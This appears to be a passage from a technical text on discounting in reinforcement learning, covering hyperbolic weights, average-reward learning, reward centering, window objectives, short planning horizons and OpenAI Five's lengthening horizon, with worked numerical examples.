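The best argument for hyperbolic weights is that they can result from uncertainty about a constant risk. Peter Sozou made this argument in 1998, and *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the mathematics. If a promised reward has a fixed chance of disappearing per unit of time (a constant hazard rate λ), it survives a delay of t with probability e^(−λt), which is equivalent to discounting at a constant rate. An agent that doesn't know λ should average this probability over the possible values of λ. When λ has an exponential distribution with mean κ, the average is exactly the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + κt).

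The version in steps is simpler. Let γ be the chance that the reward survives each step, and suppose that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average chance of surviving t steps is then

∫ γ^t dγ from 0 to 1 = 1/(1 + t)

To see why the discount rate falls with delay, suppose γ is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal probability. The first step of delay reduces the weight from 1 to 0.7. By the tenth step, the 0.5 case adds almost nothing to the weight, because the reward would probably have disappeared by then if γ were 0.5. From then on, each step multiplies the weight by about 0.9.

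*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) extends this to reinforcement learning. It shows that each policy has the same value under an uncertain hazard as under the corresponding discount function, so training with hyperbolic weights can prepare an agent for a range of possible hazards.

However, this doesn't justify preference reversals, because an agent that is still waiting has evidence that the hazard is lower. If every γ was equally likely at step 0, surviving to step t makes the higher values more likely. The chance of surviving to a later step k is then (1/(k + 1)) ÷ (1/(t + 1)), or (t + 1)/(k + 1). These are the original weights, 1/(k + 1), all multiplied by t + 1, so they meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition. An agent that updates its beliefs therefore has date-based weights and keeps to its plans.

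Suppose an agent whose discount rate depends on its age must choose between a reward of 5 at step 5 and a reward of 10 at step 8. At step 0, it values them at 0.83 and 1.11, just as a hyperbolic agent would. At step 5, it values them at 5 and 10 × 6/9 = 6.67, so it still waits. A hyperbolic agent that measured delay from step 5 would value the 10 at only 2.50 and take the 5.

Dasgupta and Maskin make this objection with the example of a tax return. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on it on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches they are tempted to put it off. On Sozou's account, each week that the task remains is evidence that it won't go away, which should make them more determined to do it on 1 April. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that "hyperbolic discounting" can refer either to separate choices with shorter and longer delays or to a single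 choice considered at different times. Sozou's argument supports the first meaning. An agent that meets a new kind of reward with an unknown hazard has reason to use 1/(1 + delay) at that moment, but it should keep measuring delays from that moment as time passes.

Dasgupta and Maskin trace reversals to a different uncertainty, about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can watch only one bush at a time. Raspberries worth 7 are due to ripen on day 5, and blackberries worth 10 on day 10. Crows that would eat the fruit arrive at a constant rate of 0.1 a day. As judged at the start, each crop also has a 5% chance of ripening on each day before it is due.

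At the start, the blackberries are worth 5.0 and the raspberries 4.6, partly because the blackberries have more days on which they could ripen early. If neither crop has ripened just before day 5, the blackberries are worth 6.7 and the raspberries 7, so the bird switches to the raspberries. It gains by switching, even though its discount rate never changes. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals urges suited to such situations, and that these urges mislead them when the timing is unusual. A planning agent that forecasts arrival times doesn't need the urges, because ordinary discounting with updated forecasts produces the useful switches. Some other choices that look hyperbolic follow from maximising reward per unit of time. Observed reversals are therefore weak evidence that an animal discounts hyperbolically, and weaker evidence that an agent should.

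### Many discount factors in one brain

A single agent can also contain a mixture of constant rates. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) models an agent as a collection of small agents, each with its own constant γ, and finds that the whole agent discounts hyperbolically. This arrangement is practical because each small agent can use the standard learning method, which relies on a constant γ.

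Learning several values for the same situation, each with a different γ, also preserves information about timing. Suppose an agent expects one reward and values it at 7.29 with a γ of 0.9 and at 1.25 with a γ of 0.5. The ratio of these values is 5.832, or (0.9/0.5)³, so the reward is three steps away and its size is 10. With only the first value, the agent couldn't distinguish this from a reward of 7.29 now.

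Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, looked for such a mixture in mice. They recorded neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine. Many neuroscientists believe these neurons signal reward prediction errors. In the first task, a thirsty mouse was given one of four smells, each of which signaled that water would arrive after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). A neuron should respond more weakly to smells that signal longer delays, and how steeply its response falls as the delay grows indicates its discount factor.

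Across 50 neurons from 8 mice, a constant discount rate fitted individual neurons better than a hyperbolic curve. Their discount factors varied widely, averaging 0.56 per second with a standard deviation of 0.21. At 0.56, water 3.75 seconds away has 11% of its immediate value. With factors one standard deviation below and above the average, it has 2% and 38%. Masset and colleagues could also use the combined responses to estimate when the water would arrive.

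In the second task, a virtual corridor moved past the mouse and water arrived 7.35 seconds after the movement began. As the water approached, some neurons became more active, some became less active, and some did one and then the other. Masset and colleagues could explain this variety in 90 neurons from 13 mice by assuming that the neurons shared one estimate of value but had different discount factors, with an average of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.23. Among the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discount factors from the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45. This suggests that the discount factor depends partly on the neuron and not just on the task, though the correlation leaves much of the variation unexplained.

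Other work finds that dopamine signals contain more than one average value. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that signals in different parts of the rat striatum, a region deep in the brain, discount future rewards at different rates. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, propose a learning method that represents the possible sizes and times of rewards together.

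The mouse experiments provide little evidence about how an agent ought to choose. Neither task offered a choice between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. Masset and colleagues also found no correlation between the neurons' discount factors and how the mice licked in anticipation of the water, their behavioural measure of discounting. The results therefore don't show that the mixture controls what mice choose, and even if mice did choose hyperbolically, they could still be making a mistake.

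An agent that knows when rewards will arrive can weight them in any way by their delay. Researchers at Indiana University are developing agents that predict rewards along a timeline, with more detail for the near future than the distant. Such an agent can adjust to a new deadline, or to a new weighting of near and distant rewards, without relearning the task.

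## Maximising the long-run average

An agent that manages a server or a power station may have no last step, and its owner may care equally about every day of service. Such an agent could maximise its average reward, the mean score per step over an endless run:

average reward = the limit of [u(1) + u(2) + … + u(n)] / n as n grows

When outcomes are uncertain, the expected score at each step replaces the actual one. The designer doesn't have to choose a horizon or a discount factor.

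*A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards* (Schwartz, 1993) argues that researchers discount rewards neither because they want to nor because they have to. A companion paper, *Thinking Locally to Act Globally* (Schwartz, 1993), shows how discounting can go wrong. An agent on "Earth" can go to "Heaven", or it can collect a reward of 1,000 and go to "Hell". With any γ below about 0.998, a discounting agent takes the 1,000. This threshold holds if, for example, every later step scores 1 in Heaven and −1 in Hell. The long-run averages are then 1 and −1, so an agent that maximises the average goes to Heaven.

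### Relative value

The average alone can't tell an agent what to do next. A delivery robot may have the same long-run average whether it starts with a full battery or an empty one, but the full battery is still better. The relative value of a state measures this advantage:

relative value of a state = the expected sum of (reward − average reward) over all later steps, starting from that state

A state's differential value, also called its bias, is the total of the rewards that follow it, after subtracting the average reward from each. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states, A, B and C, that repeat in a cycle. The step from A to B earns 3 and the other two steps earn nothing, so the average is 1. Starting from A, the rewards minus the average are 2, −1, −1, 2, −1, −1 and so on, and their running total repeats 2, 1, 0. Because the total never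 settles, we take its mean, which is 1. The same calculation gives −1 for B and 0 for C. Starting at A instead of B is therefore worth 2 extra points in total by this measure.

Relative values satisfy a version of the Bellman equation with no discount factor. A state's relative value is its reward minus the average reward, plus the relative value of the next state. For state A, this is 3 − 1 + (−1) = 1.

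### Learning the average and the relative values together

Schwartz's method, R-learning, estimates both quantities by trial and error. The agent keeps a number R for each action in each state, and one estimate of the average, all starting at 0. After each action it moves the estimates part of the way towards new targets:

target for R = reward − estimated average + the highest R in the next state

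target for the average = reward + the highest R in the next state − the highest R in the present state

The agent updates the average only when it took the action it currently rates as best. Otherwise its exploratory actions would affect the estimate, which should describe the policy it would follow without exploring. In the three-state cycle, the second target equals 1 at every step once the R values are correct: 3 − 1 − 1 from A, 0 + 0 + 1 from B, and 0 + 1 − 0 from C. The reward comes only once per cycle, but adding the change in relative value at each step spreads it evenly over the three steps.

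When the average reward is subtracted at each step, an action that earns nothing and leaves the agent where it was lowers the agent's total by one step's average reward. Discounting with a γ near 1 may barely penalise such a wasted step, and designers sometimes add a small penalty per step to make the agent hurry. Schwartz points out that designers need to know how well the best policy does to set this penalty well, whereas R-learning estimates the average reward from experience. Subtracting the average doesn't help in the earlier problem where an agent waits forever to collect a single reward, because the average there is 0 whatever the agent does.

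The method extends to actions that take different lengths of time. The standard change, which Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, is to subtract the average reward per unit of time multiplied by the action's duration. They also mention a known weakness of R-learning, that the designer has to set two separate learning rates.

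Recent theory gives a better idea of how much experience such learning needs. Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, study Q-learning, the standard method for learning discounted values, but change its discount factor during training. They assume a simulator that can try any action in any state. To estimate the best achievable average to within an error ε, their method needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to

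number of states × number of actions × (spread / ε)³

where the spread is the gap between the highest and lowest relative values. Halving the error therefore takes about 8 times as many samples, compared with 32 times under the previous guarantee for this kind of Q-learning. Finding a policy whose average is within ε of the best is harder, and their guarantee for that still implies a factor of 32. They report that a more complicated method from 2025 needs only 4 times as many. These are upper limits, so a particular task may need much less experience.

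### Centring the rewards of a discounting agent

Relative values also explain why discounting agents often learn badly when γ is close to 1. Naik and colleagues use a result that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1962:

discounted value of a state = average reward / (1 − γ) + relative value + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1

The first term is the same for every state, so it can't affect which action is best, but it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Reward centering removes this term by subtracting the agent's estimate of the average reward from every reward. The three-state cycle shows the effect.

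| γ | Discounted values of A, B and C | After centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

With a γ of 0.99, an ordinary agent has to learn that every state is worth about 100 before it can reliably detect differences of 1 or 2. An agent that uses centering can learn the differences from the start.

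Naik and colleagues tested this on a task in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs of different priority for a limited number of servers. At a γ of 0.999, ordinary Q-learning learned values of around 1,434, and the centred version learned values of around 0.5. Only ordinary Q-learning did worse at high values of γ. Adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best in an endless task, but it changed how well ordinary Q-learning learned, while the centred version was unaffected.

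The benefit depends on a good estimate of the average. The simplest estimate is a running mean of the rewards received, but this reflects the policy the agent is following, which may differ from the one it is learning about. In one of Naik and colleagues' tests, the running mean settled at about 0.5 when the true average was 0.25. They therefore propose value-based centering, which adjusts the estimate using the errors in the agent's value predictions, much as R-learning does.

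Later work is less clear about which estimate to use. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports that the running mean can do just as well in soft actor-critic, a common method for training simulated robots, and that performance still falls in some tasks when γ is large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) shows that value-based centering can become unstable in deeper neural networks, depending on how the program calculates prediction errors. *ReBound* (2026), a method for training cars to drive fast without resetting them after each collision, also uses centering to keep learning stable as γ approaches 1.

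Centering can change the goal if the task ends. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent that scores −1 at every step until it reaches a target. The average is −1, so every centred reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to reach the target. *ProRL* (2026) uses this effect on purpose to train a system that recommends sequences of items. Each item earns a positive reward on average, so the system could raise its total by making sequences longer. After centering, an extra item adds nothing on average, and the system can improve its score only by choosing better items. Centering a finite task therefore makes sense only if the designer doesn't want its length to matter.

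### Breaking ties between equal averages

In a long-run average, any finite gain or loss vanishes. In the first section's example, stream A's single score of 5 gives a mean of 5/n over the first n steps, which shrinks to 0. Stream B's single 8 also averages 0, while stream C, with 1 at every step, averages 1. An agent that maximises the average picks C, but if C is unavailable, the agent is indifferent between A, B and a stream of zeros. It is also indifferent between starting work today and starting in a thousand years. Hutter says that no finite opening stretch affects the average, which he calls both an obvious fact and a problem.

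Relative value breaks many of these ties. A and B both average 0, so their relative values are their totals, 5 and 8, and the agent picks B. Relative value also accounts for idle time. If each step is a day and the agent could have averaged 1 point a day, a thousand idle years lose it about 365,000 points.

The overtaking criterion, which ranks one stream above another if its running total eventually stays ahead, also ranks B above A, since B moves ahead at step 3 and stays there. The criterion can compare streams that have no long-run average. For example, if two such streams are identical except for one extra point at step 0, the stream with the extra point is always ahead. But the criterion leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose one stream repeats the scores 2, 0, 0, 2 for ever and another scores 1 at every step. The first stream's lead is 1, 0, −1, 0 and so on, so neither stays ahead. The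 lead averages 0, so the two streams also have equal relative values.

Blackwell's criterion is stricter. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 5 now or the same reward at step 3. The two options tie on average, on relative value and on overtaking, but the early reward is worth more at every γ below 1, so only taking it now is Blackwell optimal. The criterion favours early rewards only when the averages and the relative values are equal. It selects B over A and Heaven over Hell because each is better at every γ close enough to 1. In the last pair of streams above, it selects the one that starts with a 2, because that stream's discounted lead is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ²), which is positive at every γ below 1.

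*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* puts these criteria on one scale, called n-discount-optimality. At n = −1 a policy only has to maximise the average, and at n = 0 it must also have the best relative values. Each further level breaks more ties, and a Blackwell optimal policy satisfies them all. In principle, Blackwell's criterion spares the designer from choosing γ, but an agent that learns with a fixed γ still needs one close enough to 1, and how close depends on the environment. In the earlier waiting problem, no γ is close enough and no policy is Blackwell optimal, because the best time to stop keeps getting later as γ rises.

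### When averaging and discounting agree

Hutter found a close link between the average and the discounted value of a stream. He considered how valuable the future looks from later and later steps:

discounted value at step k = the weighted sum of scores from step k onwards / the total weight of those steps

Dividing by the total weight turns the sum into a weighted mean. Hutter proved that if this mean has a limit as k grows, and the long-run average also exists, then the limit equals the average. The theorem covers any bounded scores and any weights that never increase from one step to the next and have a finite total.

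One simple idea in his long proof is that falling weights can be built out of equal ones. For instance, weighting three scores by 3, 2 and 1 gives the same result as adding together the first score, the total of the first two and the total of all three. The discounted value is therefore a mixture of plain totals over stretches of different lengths. If plain averages over long stretches all approach the same number, the mixture should too, as long as enough of its weight is on long stretches.

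Either limit can fail to exist. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on has an average of 1/2, but with a constant γ of 0.9, its discounted value alternates for ever between about 0.526 just before each 1 and 0.474 just before each 0. In a stream with one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the average is still 1/2, but the discounted value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the later runs are far longer than the effective horizon.

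The average fails to exist if the runs double in length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on.

| Steps so far | Number of 1s | Mean so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 63 | 21 | 0.333 |

The mean keeps moving between 1/3 and about 2/3, but the discounted value of this stream can settle if the agent's horizon grows fast enough. Hutter uses weights of 1/(k ln² k), whose effective horizon grows roughly as the square of the agent's age. At late steps, the agent looks ahead over many runs at once, and the value settles at 1/2. In general, if the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted value has a limit whenever the average does. If the horizon grows no faster than that, the average has a limit whenever the discounted value does. The weights 1/(k(k + 1)) from the previous section give a horizon equal to the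 agent's age, which meets both conditions, so either both limits exist or neither does. Hutter takes this as a further reason to recommend weights of this kind.

If the long-run average doesn't exist, a designer can instead use the lowest level to which the running mean keeps returning, which is 1/3 for the doubling runs. The average always exists when the environment has finitely many states with fixed probabilities and the agent's action depends only on the current state.

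The theorem compares two measures of the same reward stream in the distant future. It doesn't imply that the two goals lead to the same choices. In Schwartz's example, an agent with a γ of 0.9 takes the 1,000 and goes to Hell. Its long-run average and its later discounted value are then both −1, as the theorem requires, but it could have had 1 by both measures.

### Limiting the bad stretches

A long-run average can hide bad stretches that keep getting longer. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (Gaba and Guha, 2025) describes a stream that scores −1 once and +1 once, then −1 twice and +1 twice, and so on. At the end of a run of n bad steps, the total is −n over n² steps, so the mean is −1/n, which approaches 0 as n grows. The stream therefore passes a test that requires a long-run average of at least 0, even though its bad stretches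 have no maximum length.

*Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2013) proposed a stricter test, the window mean-payoff objective. In its fixed form, the designer chooses a threshold and a maximum length. From some point on, every step must begin a stretch, no longer than the maximum, whose mean reaches the threshold. In the bounded form, the designer chooses only the threshold, and the stream passes if some maximum length works. Gaba and Guha's stream fails both forms at a threshold of 0. From the start of a run of n bad steps, the mean takes 2n steps to return to 0, so the stretch needed eventually exceeds any maximum. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … passes at a threshold of 1/2 with a maximum of two steps.

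Gaba and Guha describe a power plant that must produce 10 megawatts on average. It could produce 240 megawatts for one hour a day and nothing for the other 23, which is useless without storage. Applying a threshold to the average over a one-hour window rules this out. As with the earlier charging robot, the threshold is necessary because a plain moving average would leave the long-run average unchanged.

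The test can be too strict when chance is involved. *Life is Random, Time is Not* (Brihaye, Delgrange and colleagues, 2019) gives an example about recurring events instead of averages. A system repeatedly enters a state from which it recovers with probability 1/2 at each step. It meets a requirement about its behaviour in the limit on every possible run. But if it must recover within 20 steps, each visit has a chance of about one in 524,000 of breaking the requirement. Over an endless run, this will almost certainly happen infinitely often, so the system's probability of passing is 0. A limit on how often long waits occur would be a better requirement for such a system.

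The time needed to find a suitable policy depends on the version of the test. For a fixed window against an adversary who chooses the worst outcomes, Chatterjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the length of the window. They note that no polynomial algorithm was known for the ordinary average in the same setting, so the stricter test can be easier to compute. The bounded version is at least as hard as the ordinary average. If it is achievable with a threshold of 0 and whole-number scores, a window of (S − 1) × (S × W + 1) steps is enough, where S is the number of states and W is the largest score in absolute value. With 10 states and a W of 5, this is 459 steps. When the agent must satisfy the test for several kinds of score at once, even the fixed version can take exponential time.

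Designers may also want a policy that is certain to reach one payoff threshold whatever happens and reaches a higher one with probability 1. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) shows that finding such a policy still takes polynomial time for a fixed window. However, the policy may need more memory, up to roughly the window length multiplied by the number of states.

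Window objectives correct only part of what the average leaves out. The usual versions allow any finite number of violations at the start, so an agent could idle for its first thousand years and still satisfy them. A version that applies from the first step rules this out, but Brihaye and colleagues show that it is much harder to compute in random environments.

### Reward per unit of time

Behavioural ecologists have long used average reward as a model of how animals should forage. Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, work out how such an animal would appear to discount delayed rewards. Suppose a pursuit takes time t and earns r. Between one opportunity and the next, the animal spends time T on other things, earning e per unit of time. The immediate reward that would give the same long-run rate is

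equivalent immediate reward = (r − e × t) × T / (T + t)

The first factor falls linearly with delay, because the animal gives up what it could have earned elsewhere. The second falls hyperbolically, because a longer pursuit takes up a larger share of the animal's time. If the animal earns nothing elsewhere, the formula reduces to r/(1 + t/T), which is hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1/T.

Suppose T is 10 seconds and e is 0. A reward of 4 after 10 seconds is then equivalent to an immediate reward of 2, since each gives 0.2 per second over the whole cycle. If e is 0.1 per second, the equivalent falls to 1.5. Larger rewards seem to lose a smaller share of their value. Under the same conditions, a reward of 40 keeps 49% of its value, while a reward of 4 keeps 38%. A loss of 4 keeps 63%, more than a gain of the same size. Psychologists have found both patterns in people and have often treated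 them as irrational.

The formula also produces preference reversals. Suppose T is one step and the agent has no other earnings. When first offered a choice between a reward of 5 and a reward of 10 that arrives three steps after it, the agent chooses as the hyperbolic agent in the previous section did. But unlike that agent, it keeps to its plans. Suppose it chose the 10 when the 5 was ten steps away. Ten steps later, it can take the 5 immediately or wait three more steps for 5 extra points. Waiting earns 1.67 points per step, more than its overall rate of 0.71 (10/14), so it waits.

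A hyperbolic curve in an experiment with repeated choices is therefore compatible with sensible, consistent behaviour. But this doesn't mean a designer should build in hyperbolic weights. The curve depends on T and e, so an agent with a fixed κ would choose badly if either changed, while an agent that maximised the rate directly would adapt.

People and animals still make mistakes. Sutlief and colleagues cite evidence that animals decide almost perfectly whether to accept a single offer, but are too impatient when choosing between a small early reward and a larger late one. They suggest that animals give too little weight to the time spent outside the pursuit of a reward, while correctly judging the rate of reward during that time. In one example, an animal chooses between a reward of 2 after 2.5 seconds and a reward of 4.75 after 8 seconds, with 10 seconds between opportunities. If it earns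 nothing in those 10 seconds, the later reward gives the higher rate, 0.26 per second against 0.16. An animal that treated the 10 seconds as one second would calculate 0.53 for the later reward and 0.57 for the early one, and choose the early one. It would still correctly accept either reward if that were the only one offered.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

The theory of average reward mostly assumes an agent can recover from its mistakes. Schwartz assumes that every state is reachable from every other, and admits that this may fail in practice. Jiao and colleagues make a weaker assumption that still lets the agent move between all the states that matter in the long run. Under either assumption, no single mistake lowers the best average the agent can still achieve. Hutter objects that the real world is different, since "losing an arm is irreversible".

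Known, avoidable disasters are a reason to maximise the long-run average. If a robot averages a reward of 1 per step and knows that a particular jump would wreck it permanently, no finite reward would make the jump worthwhile, because its average would fall from 1 to 0. A discounting agent would jump if the reward were large enough, like the agent that goes to Hell for 1,000.

The average is much less useful when every policy eventually ends in breakdown. A careless robot might last 100 steps and a careful one a million, but both average 0 over an endless future. Relative value separates them because it then equals the total reward before the breakdown. Schwartz notes that if every step carries a 1 − γ chance of ending all rewards, R-learning's update becomes the same as discounted Q-learning's. In that case, relative value leads to the same choices as discounting.

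*ReBound* treats a collision as a delay, so its estimate of a state's value falls only by the reward the car loses while it recovers. This is reasonable if the car can drive on afterwards, but it would badly underestimate the loss from a collision that destroyed the car.

Irreversible actions cause the most trouble when the agent doesn't yet know about them. Suppose two doors lock behind anyone who enters. One leads to a score of 1 at every step and the other to 0, and nothing outside shows which is which. No learning method can guarantee the better average, whether or not it discounts. But maximising the average gives an agent more reason to experiment if it assumes it can always recover, because under that assumption occasional tries don't lower the long-run average. Suppose each try in the earlier bandit problem, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, had a 1% chance of destroying the agent. Even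 if the new option were worthless, the agent would keep trying it and would almost certainly be destroyed eventually. Before using such a schedule, a designer would need to know that the tries are safe, or let the agent make them in a simulator.

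## Looking only a short way ahead on purpose

A designer may care about an agent's results over thousands of steps and still have it plan only ten steps ahead. Forecasts usually get worse with distance, so an agent that relies on distant ones may choose badly, though a better model reduces this problem. A short horizon can also be safer, because an agent that looks far ahead may find a way to earn a high score that its designer never wanted, and this risk grows as the agent becomes more capable.

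### Planning with an unreliable model

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two discount factors. The evaluation factor is part of the problem and is used to measure how well the agent has done. The agent uses the planning factor to choose its actions, and the designer can set it lower than the evaluation factor. If the agent's model is perfect, a lower planning factor only saves computation. But if the agent has to estimate its model from limited data, a lower planning factor can also improve its results, as measured with the evaluation factor.

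Suppose action A earns 2 now. Action B earns nothing now, but the agent's model predicts that it will earn 0.1 more than A at every later step. With a planning factor of 0.9, those later gains are worth 0.9, so the agent takes A. With 0.99, they are worth 9.9, so it takes B. If the evaluation factor is 0.99, taking A loses 7.9 if the predicted gain is real, while taking B loses 2 if the gain is an accident of a small sample. A small predicted difference is more likely to be an accident when the agent has less data.

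Jiang and colleagues make the argument precise by counting policies. They fix the states, actions and rewards, then count the policies that would be optimal for at least one set of probabilities of moving between states. With a planning factor of 0 and no ties, the only such policy is to take the highest immediate reward in every state. Raising the factor can add policies to the set but never removes any. In a problem with ten states and two actions, the set grows to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies as the factor approaches 1, unless every state offers the same highest reward.

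Raising the discount factor never removes a policy from the list of those that could be optimal. If a policy is optimal at a factor of 0.5, it is also optimal at 0.9 in a slower world, where the agent has an extra 8/9 chance of staying in the same state at each step. A planner with a short list of policies has fewer ways to overfit, that is, to fit the accidents in its data.

Jiang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much the agent can lose compared with the best policy. The limit has two parts. The first comes from giving later rewards too little weight, and it shrinks to zero as the planning factor rises to the evaluation factor. The second comes from the model's inaccuracy, and it grows with the planning factor but shrinks as the agent collects more data. The total is therefore often lowest at an intermediate planning factor, which rises with the amount of data.

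This limit is too loose for choosing a planning factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the evaluation factor is 0.99, an agent can lose at most 100. But with ten states, two actions and 100 observations of each action in each state, the second part of the limit alone is several thousand at a planning factor of 0.99.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. For each problem, they produced 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 runs of ten random actions). The agent estimated a model from each dataset and planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. On average, the best planning factor rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 runs. The rise also appeared in almost every individual problem.

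No fixed discount factor did best at every data size. The designer can choose one by cross-validation, which means planning with part of the data and testing the plan on the rest. In these experiments, cross-validation did nearly as well as the best fixed factor at each size.

However, random problems like these suit a short horizon. Each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of a choice probably fade within a few steps, and few plans require giving up early reward for more reward much later. A factor of 0.65 puts more than half of the total weight on the first two steps, which makes it a poor choice for tasks whose rewards come late.

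Limited computing time can create the same trade-off. In another test, the agent had an accurate simulator of a rover searching for valuable rocks but could sample only a limited number of possible futures before each move. The agent earned the most reward when it planned to an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

### Discounting as a penalty on large estimates

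Many agents learn the values of states without a model, by moving each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that lowering the discount factor from γe to γ has exactly the same effect on this learning as keeping γe, rescaling the rewards and the learning rate, and adding a penalty:

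penalty = (γe − γ) / (2γ) × (estimated value)²

Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9, for example, adds a penalty of 0.05 times the square of each estimate, with rewards 1.1 times as large. Such penalties are a common form of regularisation, a set of methods that limit overfitting. They shrink extreme estimates, which are often due to chance when data are scarce.

Amit and colleagues tested this in 1,000 random four-by-four grid worlds. With little data, a lower discount factor made the estimated values much more accurate, even though the true values used a factor of 0.99. But a standard penalty on the size of the agent's parameters worked about as well with the factor left at 0.99, so a designer can get much of the benefit without shortening the horizon.

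The lower factor helped most when the data covered all states evenly, and when the agent moved between parts of the world so slowly that a short record was unrepresentative. Amit and colleagues point out that the equivalent penalty is weaker for states the agent rarely visits and disappears for states it never visits. A lower factor may therefore be least useful in states the agent knows little about.

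In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a conventional discount factor consistently lowered the performance of agents trained to adjust a genetic algorithm, a program that searches for solutions by mutating and recombining candidates. Some runs of the program were much longer than others. Setting the discount factor γ to 1, which removes discounting, solved the problem for an agent that learned the values of actions. However, an agent trained with PPO, a method that adjusts the policy directly, then had trouble with the high variance of its returns.

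### Where more foresight stops helping

*HaM-World* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in world models, which are neural networks that learn to predict an agent's surroundings. Its tests keep a trained model fixed and change only how far ahead the planner looks. On four simulated control tasks, the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, results on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the usual 6, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. Some of this drop may come from the search rather than the model, because longer plans are harder to search with a fixed number of samples.

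Language models also have trouble with longer plans. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that every model tested was less accurate when predicting its next three actions than when predicting only the next one, even with feedback from the tools it had already used.

A more accurate model doesn't always support a longer planning horizon. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three saved versions of a world model on one task. The version with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst at long-horizon planning. Perhaps its sharper predictions led the planner to commit to extreme actions. But the versions also differed in how much past input they used, so comparing only three can't establish the cause.

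A designer can vary the horizon from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how quickly its model's errors accumulate around each state and looks less far ahead where they accumulate fast. It learned more efficiently than the agents it was compared with. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, keeps distant targets but trains the agent to reject those it could never reach, which improved several kinds of planning agent.

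In some tasks, an agent loses nothing by looking only a short way ahead. *How long is long enough?* (2024), on energy storage, defines a forecast horizon as a span long enough that no later price can change the best decision now. For example, if electricity will be so cheap tonight that a battery should fill up regardless of tomorrow's prices, those prices can't affect what it should do this morning. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty, Battery Design* (2026) distinguishes the horizon beyond which even perfect forecasts add no profit from the best horizon under uncertainty. More generally, Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of the rewards and state transitions that limit the loss from planning only a short way ahead when the model is accurate.

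### The lengthening horizon of OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five's developers lengthened its horizon during training. In April 2019 it beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the system acted every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 times a game.

OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during one training run, which lengthened the effective horizon from 46 seconds to five minutes. At the time, most researchers believed that such long horizons would require fundamentally new methods. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the full ten months of training, during which the horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds. This horizon is the total weight of all steps multiplied by the length of a step, and the table converts it to the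 effective horizon.

| Horizon as Berner and colleagues measure it | γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a win 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | 42 seconds | practically 0 |
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 2.1 minutes | 0.00003% |
| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | 4.2 minutes | 0.06% |
| 840 seconds | 0.99984 | 9.7 minutes | 4% |

The last value of γ matches the 1 − 1/6300 in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019). At the shortest horizon, winning had almost no weight at the start of a game. The system could still learn to play well because its developers also rewarded earlier events that usually help a team win, such as gathering resources.

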